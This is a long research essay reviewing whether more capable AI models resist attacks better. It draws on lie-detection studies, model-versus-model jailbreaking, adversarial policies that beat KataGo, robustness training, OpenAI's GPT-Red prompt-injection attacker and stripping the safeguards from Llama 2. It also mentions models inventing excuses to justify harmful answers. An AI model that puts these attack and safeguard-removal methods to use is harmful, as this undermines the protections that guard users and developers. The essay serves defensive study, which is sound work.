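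The word "motivated" describes a similar pattern in people and models, but the causes differ. People may favour a conclusion because they want it to be true or because their friends believe it. In these experiments, earlier training or a hint in the prompt biased the models towards one, and the results can be explained without assuming that models want anything. Inventing an innocent customer to justify a harmful answer is also different from motivated numeracy, which is about when people check data.

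That makes rationalization a poor basis for applying the human argument to AI. Models clearly rationalize, but nobody has shown that they do it more as they become more capable, and Khursheed's results suggest that training can change it a great deal while capability stays about the same. The case that competence creates new risk is stronger, because an agent that completes more of its tasks can also complete more of an attacker's. Comprehension must matter somewhat, since an instruction can't persuade a model that can't read it. But most leading models can already read nearly anything an attacker would write, so further gains in comprehension may add few such openings.

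To test rationalization directly, researchers would give models of different capability the same safety training and the same harmful requests. They would need to count each model's harmful answers and how many of them followed an unsupported excuse. If the more capable models made more excuses but gave fewer harmful answers, they would be better at rationalizing and still harder to exploit.

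## Must an attacker be as capable as its target?

Most of the comparisons so far vary the target and take the attacker as given. On one view, the attacker's capability matters as much as the target's, because manipulating a target requires predicting its responses and planning around them. A sufficiently capable target would then be safe from anyone less capable. On the opposite view, an attacker needs only one flaw, and can find it by searching, by specializing or by luck, without being more capable overall.

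Luck plays some part when a weaker attacker wins. In 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts that AlphaGo did not anticipate his 78th move in the fourth game. AlphaGo then made an error and lost that game, though it won the other four. A single upset is only weak evidence, since the weaker side wins occasionally in most contests. The more important question is whether a weaker attacker can win reliably.

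### Liars and the people who judge them

If deceiving people required outthinking them, we would expect some people to be much harder to lie to than others. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which some participants lie or tell the truth and others judge which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

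Judgements this poor are almost useless for spotting lies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are lies. At these rates, judges would flag 47 of the lies as lies, but also 351 of the 900 truths. A flagged statement would have about a 12% chance of being a lie, compared with 10% for any statement picked at random.

Judges also tend to believe what they hear, so their accuracy depends on what share of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the same data, taking into account this bias and the fact that experimenters usually make half of all statements lies. Judges with the same tendencies would be right about 60% of the time if only 10% of statements were lies, but about 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing, if 90% were lies.

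Bond and DePaulo's 2008 follow-up, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, is more relevant to the relative ability of deceiver and deceived. It pooled 247 samples and separated real differences between people from measurement noise. People hardly differed in their ability to detect lies, with a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point. Even if intelligence explained all of that variation, someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence would catch less than 2 percentage points more lies than the average person. Professional experience doesn't seem to help either. Across 108 studies with 16,537 participants, police officers, detectives and judges were no more accurate than students.

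Liars differed more than judges did. Some people's lies were easier to detect, and some people seemed honest whether or not they were lying. The liar's credibility affected the outcome more than any other difference between individuals. An honest manner has no obvious connection with general ability, so a liar of modest intelligence who has one may do better than a cleverer liar who doesn't. There is less evidence on liars than on judges, though, because the median experiment in the 2006 collection had about 42 judges and only 16 speakers.

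Being cleverer than a liar may be of little use in detecting the lie, because the liar's behaviour contains so little information for even a brilliant judge to use. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars give few valid ones. The evidence favoured the second explanation.

The judges in these experiments could only watch or listen, which limits how far the result extends. A fraudulent email often contains better clues, such as an odd address, and its reader can telephone the supposed sender. Ability could matter much more for targets who can investigate.

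### Language models attacking each other

Panfilov and colleagues address the question more directly, because they varied the capability of both attacker and target. They tested more than 500 pairs of language models, with one model attacking the other. The attackers imitated human testers, who talk to a model and adjust their approach when it refuses. The *capability gap* is the attacker's score on a general benchmark minus the target's, so it is negative when the target is more capable.

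More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers summarized this with an S-shaped curve that predicts the attack success rate against a given target from the capability gap between them. The curve is steepest in the middle and nearly flat where either side is far ahead, because a success rate can't go above 100% or below 0%.

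A simple curve of this kind has the form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + k × gap

Here p is the attack success rate, b determines how often attacks succeed when attacker and target are equally capable, and k determines how quickly success changes with the capability gap between them. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. It makes sense to convert the benchmark scores to log-odds too, because moving from 95% to 98% removes 60% of a model's remaining errors, while moving from 50% to 53% removes only 6%.

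Suppose that b = 0 and k = 2, and that a human attacker would score 90% on the benchmark. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Against a target that scores 95%, the gap is ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.20 − 2.94, or about −0.75. The log-odds of success are then about −1.5, which corresponds to a success rate of 18%. The same calculation for other targets gives:

| Target's benchmark score | Capability gap | Attack success rate |
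|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.46 | 72% |
| 90% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | −0.75 | 18% |
| 98% | −1.69 | 3% |

People's abilities stay about the same while models improve, so human attackers fall further behind their targets with each generation of models. Panfilov and colleagues conclude from this that people may become ineffective at jailbreaking future models. They also conclude that attackers who use AI models gain on a system already in use, because its capability stays fixed while the models anyone can download get better.

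Attack success also correlated with high scores on the social science parts of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. This suggests understanding people, or texts written by people, may help an attacker more than general ability. But models that do well in one subject usually do well in others, so it is hard to tell from a correlation which skill matters. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

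### How far the curve extends

The evidence about attackers is clearer than the evidence about targets. When several attackers try the same target, its safety training is constant, so differences in success must come from the attackers. More capable targets, however, may also have had more safety training. The curve relates success only to the capability gap between attacker and target, so it can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of capability.

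If safety training accounted for all of that difference, the forecast would depend on developers continuing to increase that training, and a highly capable model released without it would be as easy for a person to jailbreak as a weak one.

This concern is realistic, because the four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted. Heavy safety tuning can apparently lower attack success a great deal at a given capability gap, which means a lower b in the formula. A useful test would be to give copies of one model different amounts of safety training and run the same attackers against each copy. If training only lowers b, the curves should have the same slope but different positions.

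The attacks also covered only part of what an attacker can do. They used human-like conversation, where we would expect intelligence to matter most. An attacker who can download a model can work from its internals instead, which doesn't require skill at persuasion.

Benchmark scores are also a doubtful measure of a human attacker's skill. Someone who has spent years looking for weaknesses in chatbots may do badly on university-level chemistry questions and still be a far more dangerous attacker than a chemist. People can also work in groups and use AI models to help them, so their effective capability isn't fixed. In the public competitions, participants hijacked every model, including ones that would outscore nearly all of them on academic tests. They made a great many attempts and mostly used hidden instructions, which the curve doesn't cover.

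### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The best-known evidence that a weaker attacker can win reliably comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, even though KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans and the adversary itself lost to human amateurs.

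KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. Each step in that search is called a *visit*. The 97.3% result was against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move.

The adversary learned in a similar way, but it only ever played KataGo. Wang's team used three main techniques:

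- It learned only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate a good player, when the aim was to find what beats this particular one.
- When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could feed any position to the network and see its output, but they didn't use its internal weights.
- It started against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers moved it on to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

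This training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The resulting adversary plays strangely. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. A person can see the danger coming, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo lost somewhat less often when it searched more. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used 1 million visits per move, and 72% when it used 10 million. But 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't help it and may have hurt, which is hard to explain if it was winning by searching further ahead.

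The adversary beats KataGo even though KataGo beats professionals and amateurs beat the adversary, so these results can't be put on a single scale of ability. Such a scale would predict that the adversary almost never beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern because an opponent that was simply better at Go would not have shown that KataGo had an exploitable weakness.

A Go expert on the team also learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

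The attacker arguably included not just the adversary but also the skilled researchers, powerful learning method and 2,223 days of processing on a data-centre chip that produced it. Still, none of these could have beaten KataGo at ordinary Go, and the attack took much less computing power than KataGo's developers had used. A target may be safe from someone who simply plays it and still be vulnerable to someone who can run a long search beforehand.

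A more serious objection is that KataGo is good at only one thing. It can't consider why its opponent is playing oddly, and nobody can warn it in words about rings. A general system might notice the odd play or understand the warning, so the result doesn't show that a weak attacker could beat a general system with an equally large advantage. But it does count against the idea that being far better at a task protects a system from weaker opponents at that task.

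### Attempts to repair Go programs

Wang's team had already made one repair that stopped an attack but didn't prevent a new one. Their first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, tricked a version that didn't search into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. The team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Repeating the same training procedure against the repaired program produced an adversary that used the ring attack.

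KataGo's developer responded to that attack in December 2022 by starting a small share of practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new version with only 32 visits. After further training with about half as much computing power as before, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

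Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. Go should be relatively easy to defend, because an attacker can make only legal moves and the best programs are far better than people. The first defence, which KataGo's developer was already using, was to train the program on ring positions. For the second, the team spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the flaw came from the kind KataGo uses.

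| Defence | Attack trained against it | Games won by the attacker | Visits by the defended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | A new trick without rings | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger rings | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A newly trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
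| A different kind of network | A retrained ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

Finding the trick without rings took about 6% as much computing power as training KataGo, the program it beat. The adversary arranges the board so that KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier position, which Go's rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

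Tseng and colleagues found that the defences made attacks take more resources but didn't make them impossible. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo, while the newly trained adversary in the table won only 4% against the defended program. When the defended program used 512 visits, the new adversary won 81%. The last adversary in the nine-round series used about a quarter of the defended program's training compute and still won 42% of games against much deeper search.

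Changing the network helped less than one might hope. Even the original ring adversary, which had never played the new program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The team concluded that KataGo's type of network wasn't the cause and suspects that self-play training is. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach a position that exposes the mistake. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested the ring attack on programs that combine both types of network. Tseng and colleagues report that these programs were more robust than a similar-sized program of the usual type but still vulnerable.

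### Finding one flaw and covering them all

A common explanation for these failures is that an attacker has to find only one flaw, while the defender has to cover all of them. Suppose a system has 100 possible flaws and its developer has a 99% chance of closing each one, independently of the others. The chance of closing all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one flaw stays open about 63% of the time.

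That result depends on the flaws being independent. If all 100 came from one misunderstanding that a single lesson could correct, the chance of closing them all would be 99%. People seem to learn about rings roughly this way. Tseng and colleagues point out that a novice can easily be told how to defend against the attack, and that variations in the shape inside the ring make little difference to a person. For the Go programs, a slightly different ring was apparently a new problem, and they lost to it even after training that had made them nearly immune to earlier ones.

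How well a defence generalizes may therefore matter more than how capable the target is. It is plausible that broad understanding makes lessons generalize and that Go programs lack it, which would support the view that capable AI will be secure. But the Go programs also show that judging understanding by performance can be misleading. Before anyone found the ring attack, their results gave every reason to think that they understood which groups of stones were safe.

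Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds of training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The attacker still had an advantage, largely because it moved last. The researchers froze the defended program and then let the adversary train against it for as long as their computing budget allowed. They suggest letting the defender keep learning while the adversary searches, which could reduce the attacker's advantage. An AI company can do this to some extent with a model that runs on its own servers.

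A target can also go unbeaten for years because its flaws are hard to find and nobody has looked in the right way. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it constantly. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of its weaknesses before their automated search found them.

### What the attacker has to work with

The experiments disagree less than they first seem to, because the attackers had different resources.

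| Attacker | General ability compared with the target | Access to the target | Attempts | Knowledge of a specific flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person lying to a stranger | Similar on average | A statement | Usually one | None | Judges recognize 47% of lies |
| Language model jailbreaking another | From lower to higher | Conversation | Up to 25 per request | None from a search beforehand | Success drops sharply once the target is more capable |
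| Trained Go adversary | Far lower | Unlimited queries to a copy | Extensive practice games | Found by search | Wins 97% of games |
| Go expert using the ring attack | Far lower | Ordinary games | One game at a time | Learned from game records | Wins over 90% against one program |

The Go expert is the most informative case. Before studying the adversary's games, the expert would almost certainly have lost to KataGo. Afterwards the expert nearly always won, with no change in general ability and no special access during play. Knowing the flaw reduced the skill required to win from superhuman to human, though a beginner might still have failed to carry out the plan.

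General ability probably matters most to attackers with no other advantage. A model that gets 25 tries and learns about its target only through conversation has to improvise an attack that works, and Panfilov and colleagues found that weaker models were bad at this. More attempts reduce the disadvantage without making the attacker more capable. In the invented example, the human attacker succeeds 18% of the time against the target that scores 95%. If that rate came from 25 independent tries on equally difficult requests, the same attacker would succeed about 86% of the time with 250 tries. The real increase would probably be smaller.

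Weak attackers can reuse attacks that strong attackers discovered. When the organizers of the indirect injection competition took attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and replayed them on other models, many worked. Replaying an attack takes no skill, so discovering a flaw can require much more capability than exploiting it.

An experiment like the Go expert's would show how much this matters for language models. Researchers could repeat the tests of attacker and target pairs, but give half of the weaker attackers records of successful attacks by stronger ones. If the success rate of attackers with these records still fell sharply once the target was more capable, carrying out an attack would itself require high capability. If most of the drop disappeared, the curve would mostly reflect how hard attacks are to discover. The Go results suggest some of the drop would disappear. If so, people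 may lose the ability to find new jailbreaks by hand well before they lose the ability to use ones found by a more capable AI.

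## Does robustness training work better on more capable models?

Go programs trained on ring attacks still lost to slightly different rings. A system with broader understanding might learn more from the same training. If so, capability could protect a model mainly by making targeted defences more effective, even where it offers little protection by itself.

Comparing one model before and after robustness training can show that the training works. To show that it works better on more capable models, researchers have to make the same comparison on at least two models of different capability, which most of the evidence doesn't include.

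### Which people gain most from training

*Why Does Cognitive Training Yield Inconsistent Benefits?* (Traut, Guild and Munakata, 2021) distinguishes two patterns in how people benefit from training in skills such as memory. In *compensation*, the people who start out worst gain most, while in *magnification*, the people who start out best do. In these terms, the claim that robustness training works better on more capable models is a claim of magnification.

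Short training sessions can reduce people's biases. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) found reductions of at least 24% from a single training game and 19% from a single video, including on kinds of problems the training hadn't covered. The games warned players about a bias, explained which way it pushes them, and gave them practice with personal feedback.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier et al., 2019) tested one of these games on 290 graduate students who didn't know that anyone was measuring its effect. The game dealt with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In one of their courses, the students decided whether to go ahead with a risky race, in a business case modelled on the space shuttle Challenger launch. Some played the game before the case and some afterwards. Those who had already played were 19%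 less likely to choose to race, according to the paper's abstract, although the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* gives 29%. The effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11.

In an article for PsyPost, the researchers add that the effect remained when they controlled for grades, cognitive reflection and scores on the GMAT, a business school admissions test. So the trained group didn't do better just because it happened to be cleverer. But controlling for these measures doesn't show whether cleverer students gained more from the game.

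A sample of 290 is probably too small to show that. Suppose researchers split the sample at median ability and subtract the training effect in the lower half from the effect in the upper half. The standard error of this difference is twice that of the overall effect. If the difference is half as large as the overall effect, they need 16 times as many people to detect it equally well, or about 4,600.

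Good training could also compensate for lower ability. In *Adieu Bias*, French speakers received a short explanation of problems such as the one about the bat and the ball. Correct answers rose by 45% even among their first, intuitive responses. According to Stanovich, ability helps people notice and override a wrong intuition. People whose intuition is already right don't need to override it, so ability may matter less after good training.

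### Inoculation against misinformation

*Inoculation* means warning people about misinformation in advance and giving them counterarguments or weakened examples. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether inoculation works better on more reflective people. Most of the 6,816 participants read one of six short inoculation texts and then 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation. After each tweet, they rated how they felt about climate action.

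Cognitive reflection made no clear difference to how well the texts worked overall (P = 0.61). A more detailed analysis suggested that reflective people gained more from texts offering facts or a way to judge accuracy, and less from texts about trust, morality or emotion (P = 0.036). The estimate was small, amounting by the twentieth tweet to about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale between people who got all four reflection questions right and people who got none.

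The texts barely worked, which limits what we can conclude from this result. The tweets worsened people's feelings about climate action by 0.33 standard deviations, and the protection each text gave was smaller than 0.20 and possibly zero. Even a doubling of such a small effect would be hard to detect.

Other inoculations have worked better, at least for a while. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) followed up three kinds of inoculation in five experiments with 11,759 people. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

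| Inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the scientific consensus about climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six misleading techniques | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not given | 0.23 | 0.44, with a video to refresh memory |

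Most studies can't show this decline. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that 35 measured the effect immediately after the inoculation.

Maertens and colleagues found that people who remembered the lesson better were better protected. If more able people remember lessons for longer, their protection might also last longer, but these experiments didn't measure general ability. Forgetting is less of a problem for an AI model, which keeps what it has learned until its developer trains it again.

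The human evidence is weak either way. On logic problems, warnings seem to help more able people most, and Ballarini and Sloman's menu of interpretations helped only their more numerate students. But the one large study that tested whether more able people benefit more from help in resisting misinformation found no clear overall effect.

### One result, three ways to score it

Whether training "works better" on a model can depend on the measure. Suppose training divides the odds of a successful attack by 9 for every model, whatever its starting odds.

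| Attack success before training | After training | Percentage points removed | Share of successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 40 | 44% |
| 50% | 10% | 40 | 80% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 8.8 | 88% |

If the more robust models are also the more capable ones, the training looks less valuable for the most capable model in percentage points, more valuable as the share of successful attacks it prevents, and equally valuable in odds. Any claim that capability multiplies the value of training therefore needs to specify a measure. Odds are a sensible default because they can keep falling by the same factor however low the attack success rate gets, whereas percentage-point drops must shrink as the rate nears zero.

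Howe and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size in undefended classifiers. They then adversarially trained the same kinds of model, with 200 new attacked texts in each round. They made the attacks stronger as training went on, because attacks of a fixed strength soon stopped working.

Training helped models of every size. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training took it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

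Models of different sizes improved at similar rates when measured by odds. Larger models that started out more robust kept their lead but didn't extend it. This counts against a strict version of the multiplier claim, at least for attacks like those in training.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, perhaps partly because they started out more robust. They also needed more computing power, because the computation per round grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model ten times as large that needs half as many rounds uses about five times as much computing power.

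A developer with a limited supply of good attacks would therefore get more from adversarially training a larger model, but if computing power is fixed, training a smaller model would help more. Companies may be more likely, though, to set aside a share of the computing power used to train the model. All the Pythia models learned from the same amount of text, so a round of adversarial training uses about the same share of the original computing power at every size. By that measure, larger models again benefit more.

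### Attacks that differ from the training

Real attackers can use attacks that weren't in the training data. Howe and colleagues therefore trained models on one kind of attack and tested them on another. As before, each attack added either a random string or one found by search.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Which models benefited most |
|---|---|---|
| Strings from a strong search, at the end of the text | Strings from a weaker search, at the end | All sizes about equally |
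| Random strings, at the end | Strings from a strong search, at the end | Smaller models |
| Strings from a strong search, at the end | The same kind, nine-tenths of the way through | Larger models |
| Strings from a strong search, at the end | The same kind, at the start | None reliably |

In the second row, which shows compensation, training on random strings cut the stronger attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but did little for large ones. The researchers suspect that small models still had to learn something simple, that odd text at the end of the input is irrelevant, whereas large models needed harder examples.

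The third row is the best evidence for the multiplier claim. When the string moved, large models kept most of the robustness they had gained, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. But this advantage depended on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters handled the moved string when classifying spam but not in the harder task of judging harmlessness.

Moving a string a short way is a small change, and moving it to the start defeated the training at every model size, though the researchers ran that test only once per model because it was expensive. Larger models seem to generalize somewhat more broadly from the training, but attackers can change far more than a string's position.

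### The race between attack and defence

A developer also needs to know how much more an attacker must spend when the developer spends more on defence. Howe and colleagues estimated the computing power an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of texts after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to the formula:

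attack compute needed = k × (defence compute)^s

The slope s determines how quickly the attacker's cost grows, and k is the starting level. If s is 1, doubling the defence doubles the attacker's cost. If s is below 1, an attacker can keep the same success rate with a smaller proportional increase than the defender's. These values of s are illustrative:

| s | Attacker's cost after 100 times as much defence | Increase in defence needed to make attacks 100 times as costly |
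|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 times as high | 100 million times |
| 0.5 | 10 times as high | 10,000 times |
| 0.8 | 40 times as high | About 320 times |
| 1 | 100 times as high | 100 times |

The measured slope was below 1 at every model size, so attackers had the advantage when both sides increased their resources at the same rate. The slope favored attackers even more when the attack differed from the one used in training.

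But larger models were closer to the point where an attack takes more computing power than the defence. The researchers conclude that, if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually pass that point.

Suppose k in the formula grows with the number of parameters N as N^g. If a developer makes both the model and the defence budget ten times as large, the attacker's cost rises by a factor of 10^(g + s). This cost rises faster than the defence budget only if g + s is greater than 1. With s = 0.5, g would have to be above 0.5. Developers already build larger models for other reasons, so they would get the protection that comes from model size without spending extra on it.

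There are several reasons to be cautious about the extrapolation:

- Size. The largest model in these experiments had about 12 billion parameters, and the trend would have to hold well beyond that.
- The measure. Each query costs more on a larger model, so the attacker's computing bill would rise with size even if the number of tries stayed the same. An attacker who uses a company's online service doesn't pay that bill directly and may care more about the number of tries.
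- Changes in method. The researchers note that cheaper ways of finding training examples could help the defender. Better attacks could help the other side just as much.
- Value. In a 2024 talk on an earlier version of this research, Gleave pointed out that larger models are harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting.

In that talk, Gleave said the balance didn't seem to change much with scale, so the hopeful trend is a fairly recent reading of similar experiments. He also said defence took orders of magnitude more computing power than attack. That comparison makes defence look worse than it is, because the attack figure covers a single text, while one round of training protects every copy of a model against every attacker. If training takes 1,000 times as much computing power as one attack, it could still be worthwhile for a model that faces millions of attacks.

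The extrapolation is a reasonable hypothesis about classifiers and odd strings of text, but those cases differ too much from agents reading persuasive emails to support a forecast about such agents.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied robustness training to leading models on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The company used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent flagship models. The attacker learns by playing against defender models:

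1. The training system picks an ordinary task, such as searching a company's files, and one place where an outsider could have planted text.
2. The attacker writes something for that place, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender does the task with the final attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what it wanted, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
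5. The system updates both models on the results and starts again.

The attacker and defender each have to keep improving because the other does. The defender is also rewarded for finishing the task, which discourages it from resisting attacks by doing nothing. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers gave it several defenders with different weaknesses.

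OpenAI then used attacks from the finished GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, the flagship model it released in July 2026. The researchers kept some attacks and kinds of task out of that training so they could test the model on them.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Replaying attacks that people wrote for the 2025 indirect injection competition | It resisted all of them, after a correction for one grading error |
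| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from that competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Especially strong attacks and kinds of task left out of training | It resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | It resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on the hardest test of direct injections one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

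Replaying old attacks is a fairly easy test because nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red does adapt its attacks, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red. The defended Go programs did much worse against a newly trained adversary than against familiar ones. An equally demanding test of GPT-5.6 would use a new attacker trained against it from scratch.

A model can also look robust because it refuses legitimate requests. OpenAI reports that it tested for this over-refusal and that normal capabilities were unaffected, but neither account gives a figure. The requirement to finish the task makes it less likely that GPT-5.6 improved just by refusing more, but a published over-refusal rate would be better evidence.

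### Why GPT-5.6 doesn't settle the question

GPT-5.6 is more capable than GPT-5.1 and also had much better training against attacks. Separating the two effects takes four results, and the comparison provides only two of them:

| | Without GPT-Red's attacks in training | With GPT-Red's attacks in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Resisted 5.2% of attacks imitating its reasoning | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | Resisted 95.9% |

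The published results don't show how much capability added to the benefit of the new training. If GPT-5.1 would also have reached about 95% with that training, capability added little. If GPT-5.1 would have reached only 40% with it, and GPT-5.6 would have stayed near 5% without it, capability greatly increased the benefit.

The models released between these two don't help much, because OpenAI had been training them on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. The two accounts differ on whether this training began with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3. Other defensive work also increased. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that it tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release and used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many requests.

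One experiment in the GPT-Red paper does show that the training itself matters. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't learn and couldn't practise on the defender, the second didn't learn but could practise, and the third learned through play. The defender trained against the third improved fastest and was the most robust to attacks outside the training set. Since the defenders all started from the same model, the difference must come from the training. Repeating this with defenders of several sizes would have tested the multiplier claim.

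In the GPT-5.6 family, Sol, apparently the largest model, was slightly easier to hijack than the smaller ones. If they all had the same robustness training, this is a weak hint against the idea that such training works better on more capable models.

More capable models may also make training more valuable by serving as better attackers, which find more weaknesses for the next model to learn from. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, which roughly matched human attackers even without special training. After training, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI. But this benefit doesn't depend on the defender's capability, since a weaker model could learn from the same attacks. Outsiders will also have better models for finding weaknesses.

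### Results from other developers

Evidence from other companies also shows that targeted defences work, but most of it doesn't show whether they work better on more capable models. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) describes a defence by Anthropic that puts filter models around the main one to block harmful requests and answers. In automated tests, the filters cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. In a public trial in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels after five days, and one of them found a jailbreak that worked on every question. An early version blocked some legitimate requests and used about 20% more computing power.

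Late in 2024, Gray Swan held a competition to jailbreak 25 models. Only two resisted, both Gray Swan's own prototypes. They used *circuit breakers*, which interrupt a model when its internal activity resembles the activity that produces harmful answers. A Gray Swan co-founder co-wrote the AI Frontiers article. The contest compared different models with different defences, so it can't show how much the benefit depends on capability. Google DeepMind's training of Gemini against an automated attacker can't show this either.

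Researchers can also study a defence by removing it. AI Frontiers reports that researchers spent $200 to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 while preserving its overall capabilities. Its safety had therefore depended on training that could be removed separately. If researchers did this to models of several sizes and measured the change in attack success each time, they would have the kind of undefended baseline that is missing for GPT-5.6.

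### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The ideal experiment would start with models that differ in capability and little else, such as several sizes of one design that have learned from the same text and had no safety training. Researchers would leave one copy of each model undefended and give another copy a fixed amount of robustness training. They would then attack every copy and fit a formula such as:

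ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × c + e × d + m × c × d

Here p is the attack success rate, c is capability and d is the amount of defence. b is the effect of capability without defence, and e is the effect of defence when c is zero, which researchers could define as the capability of the average model. The multiplier claim concerns m. If m is negative, defence reduces the odds of a successful attack by a larger factor on more capable models. If m is zero, capability and defence affect those odds independently. If m is positive, less capable models benefit more from defence.

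Researchers have to specify whether "a fixed amount" of training means equal numbers of examples or equal computing power, since Howe and colleagues found that larger models do better than smaller ones by the first measure but worse by the second. The simplest solution is to run the experiment both ways. Researchers also have to choose the training attacks. If every model gets the same attacks, some will be too easy for the strongest model to learn much from, but if an attacker tailors them to each model, the models no longer get the same training. Trying both would show whether capable models learn more from the same attacks, or only from attacks tailored to them.

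The tests should use kinds of attack left out of training, such as persuasive messages for models that trained on hidden commands. They should also include a new attacker that gets the same budget to practise against each finished model. Otherwise, the experiment would mostly measure how well models memorize familiar tricks. As a control, experimenters should openly ask each model to do what the attacker wants, to identify attacks that failed only because the model couldn't do the task. They should also give it legitimate instructions that look a little suspicious, to check for over-refusal.

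A moderate sample can be enough to compare how much training helps two models. Suppose training lowers attack success from 50% to 20% on a weaker model and from 30% to 5% on a stronger one. The odds of a successful attack fall by a factor of 4 on the weaker model and about 8 on the stronger one. With 500 independent attacks on each model before training and another 500 after, researchers would detect a difference this large about three times in four. They would need to test several pairs of models, because any two could differ by chance in how they respond to training.

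The models are the most expensive part of this experiment, so academic researchers can afford to run it only on small ones, and the results may not carry over to the most capable models. A company like OpenAI already trains models of several sizes and has a strong automated attacker. It would mainly need to keep an undefended copy of each model and give the other copies equal amounts of robustness training.
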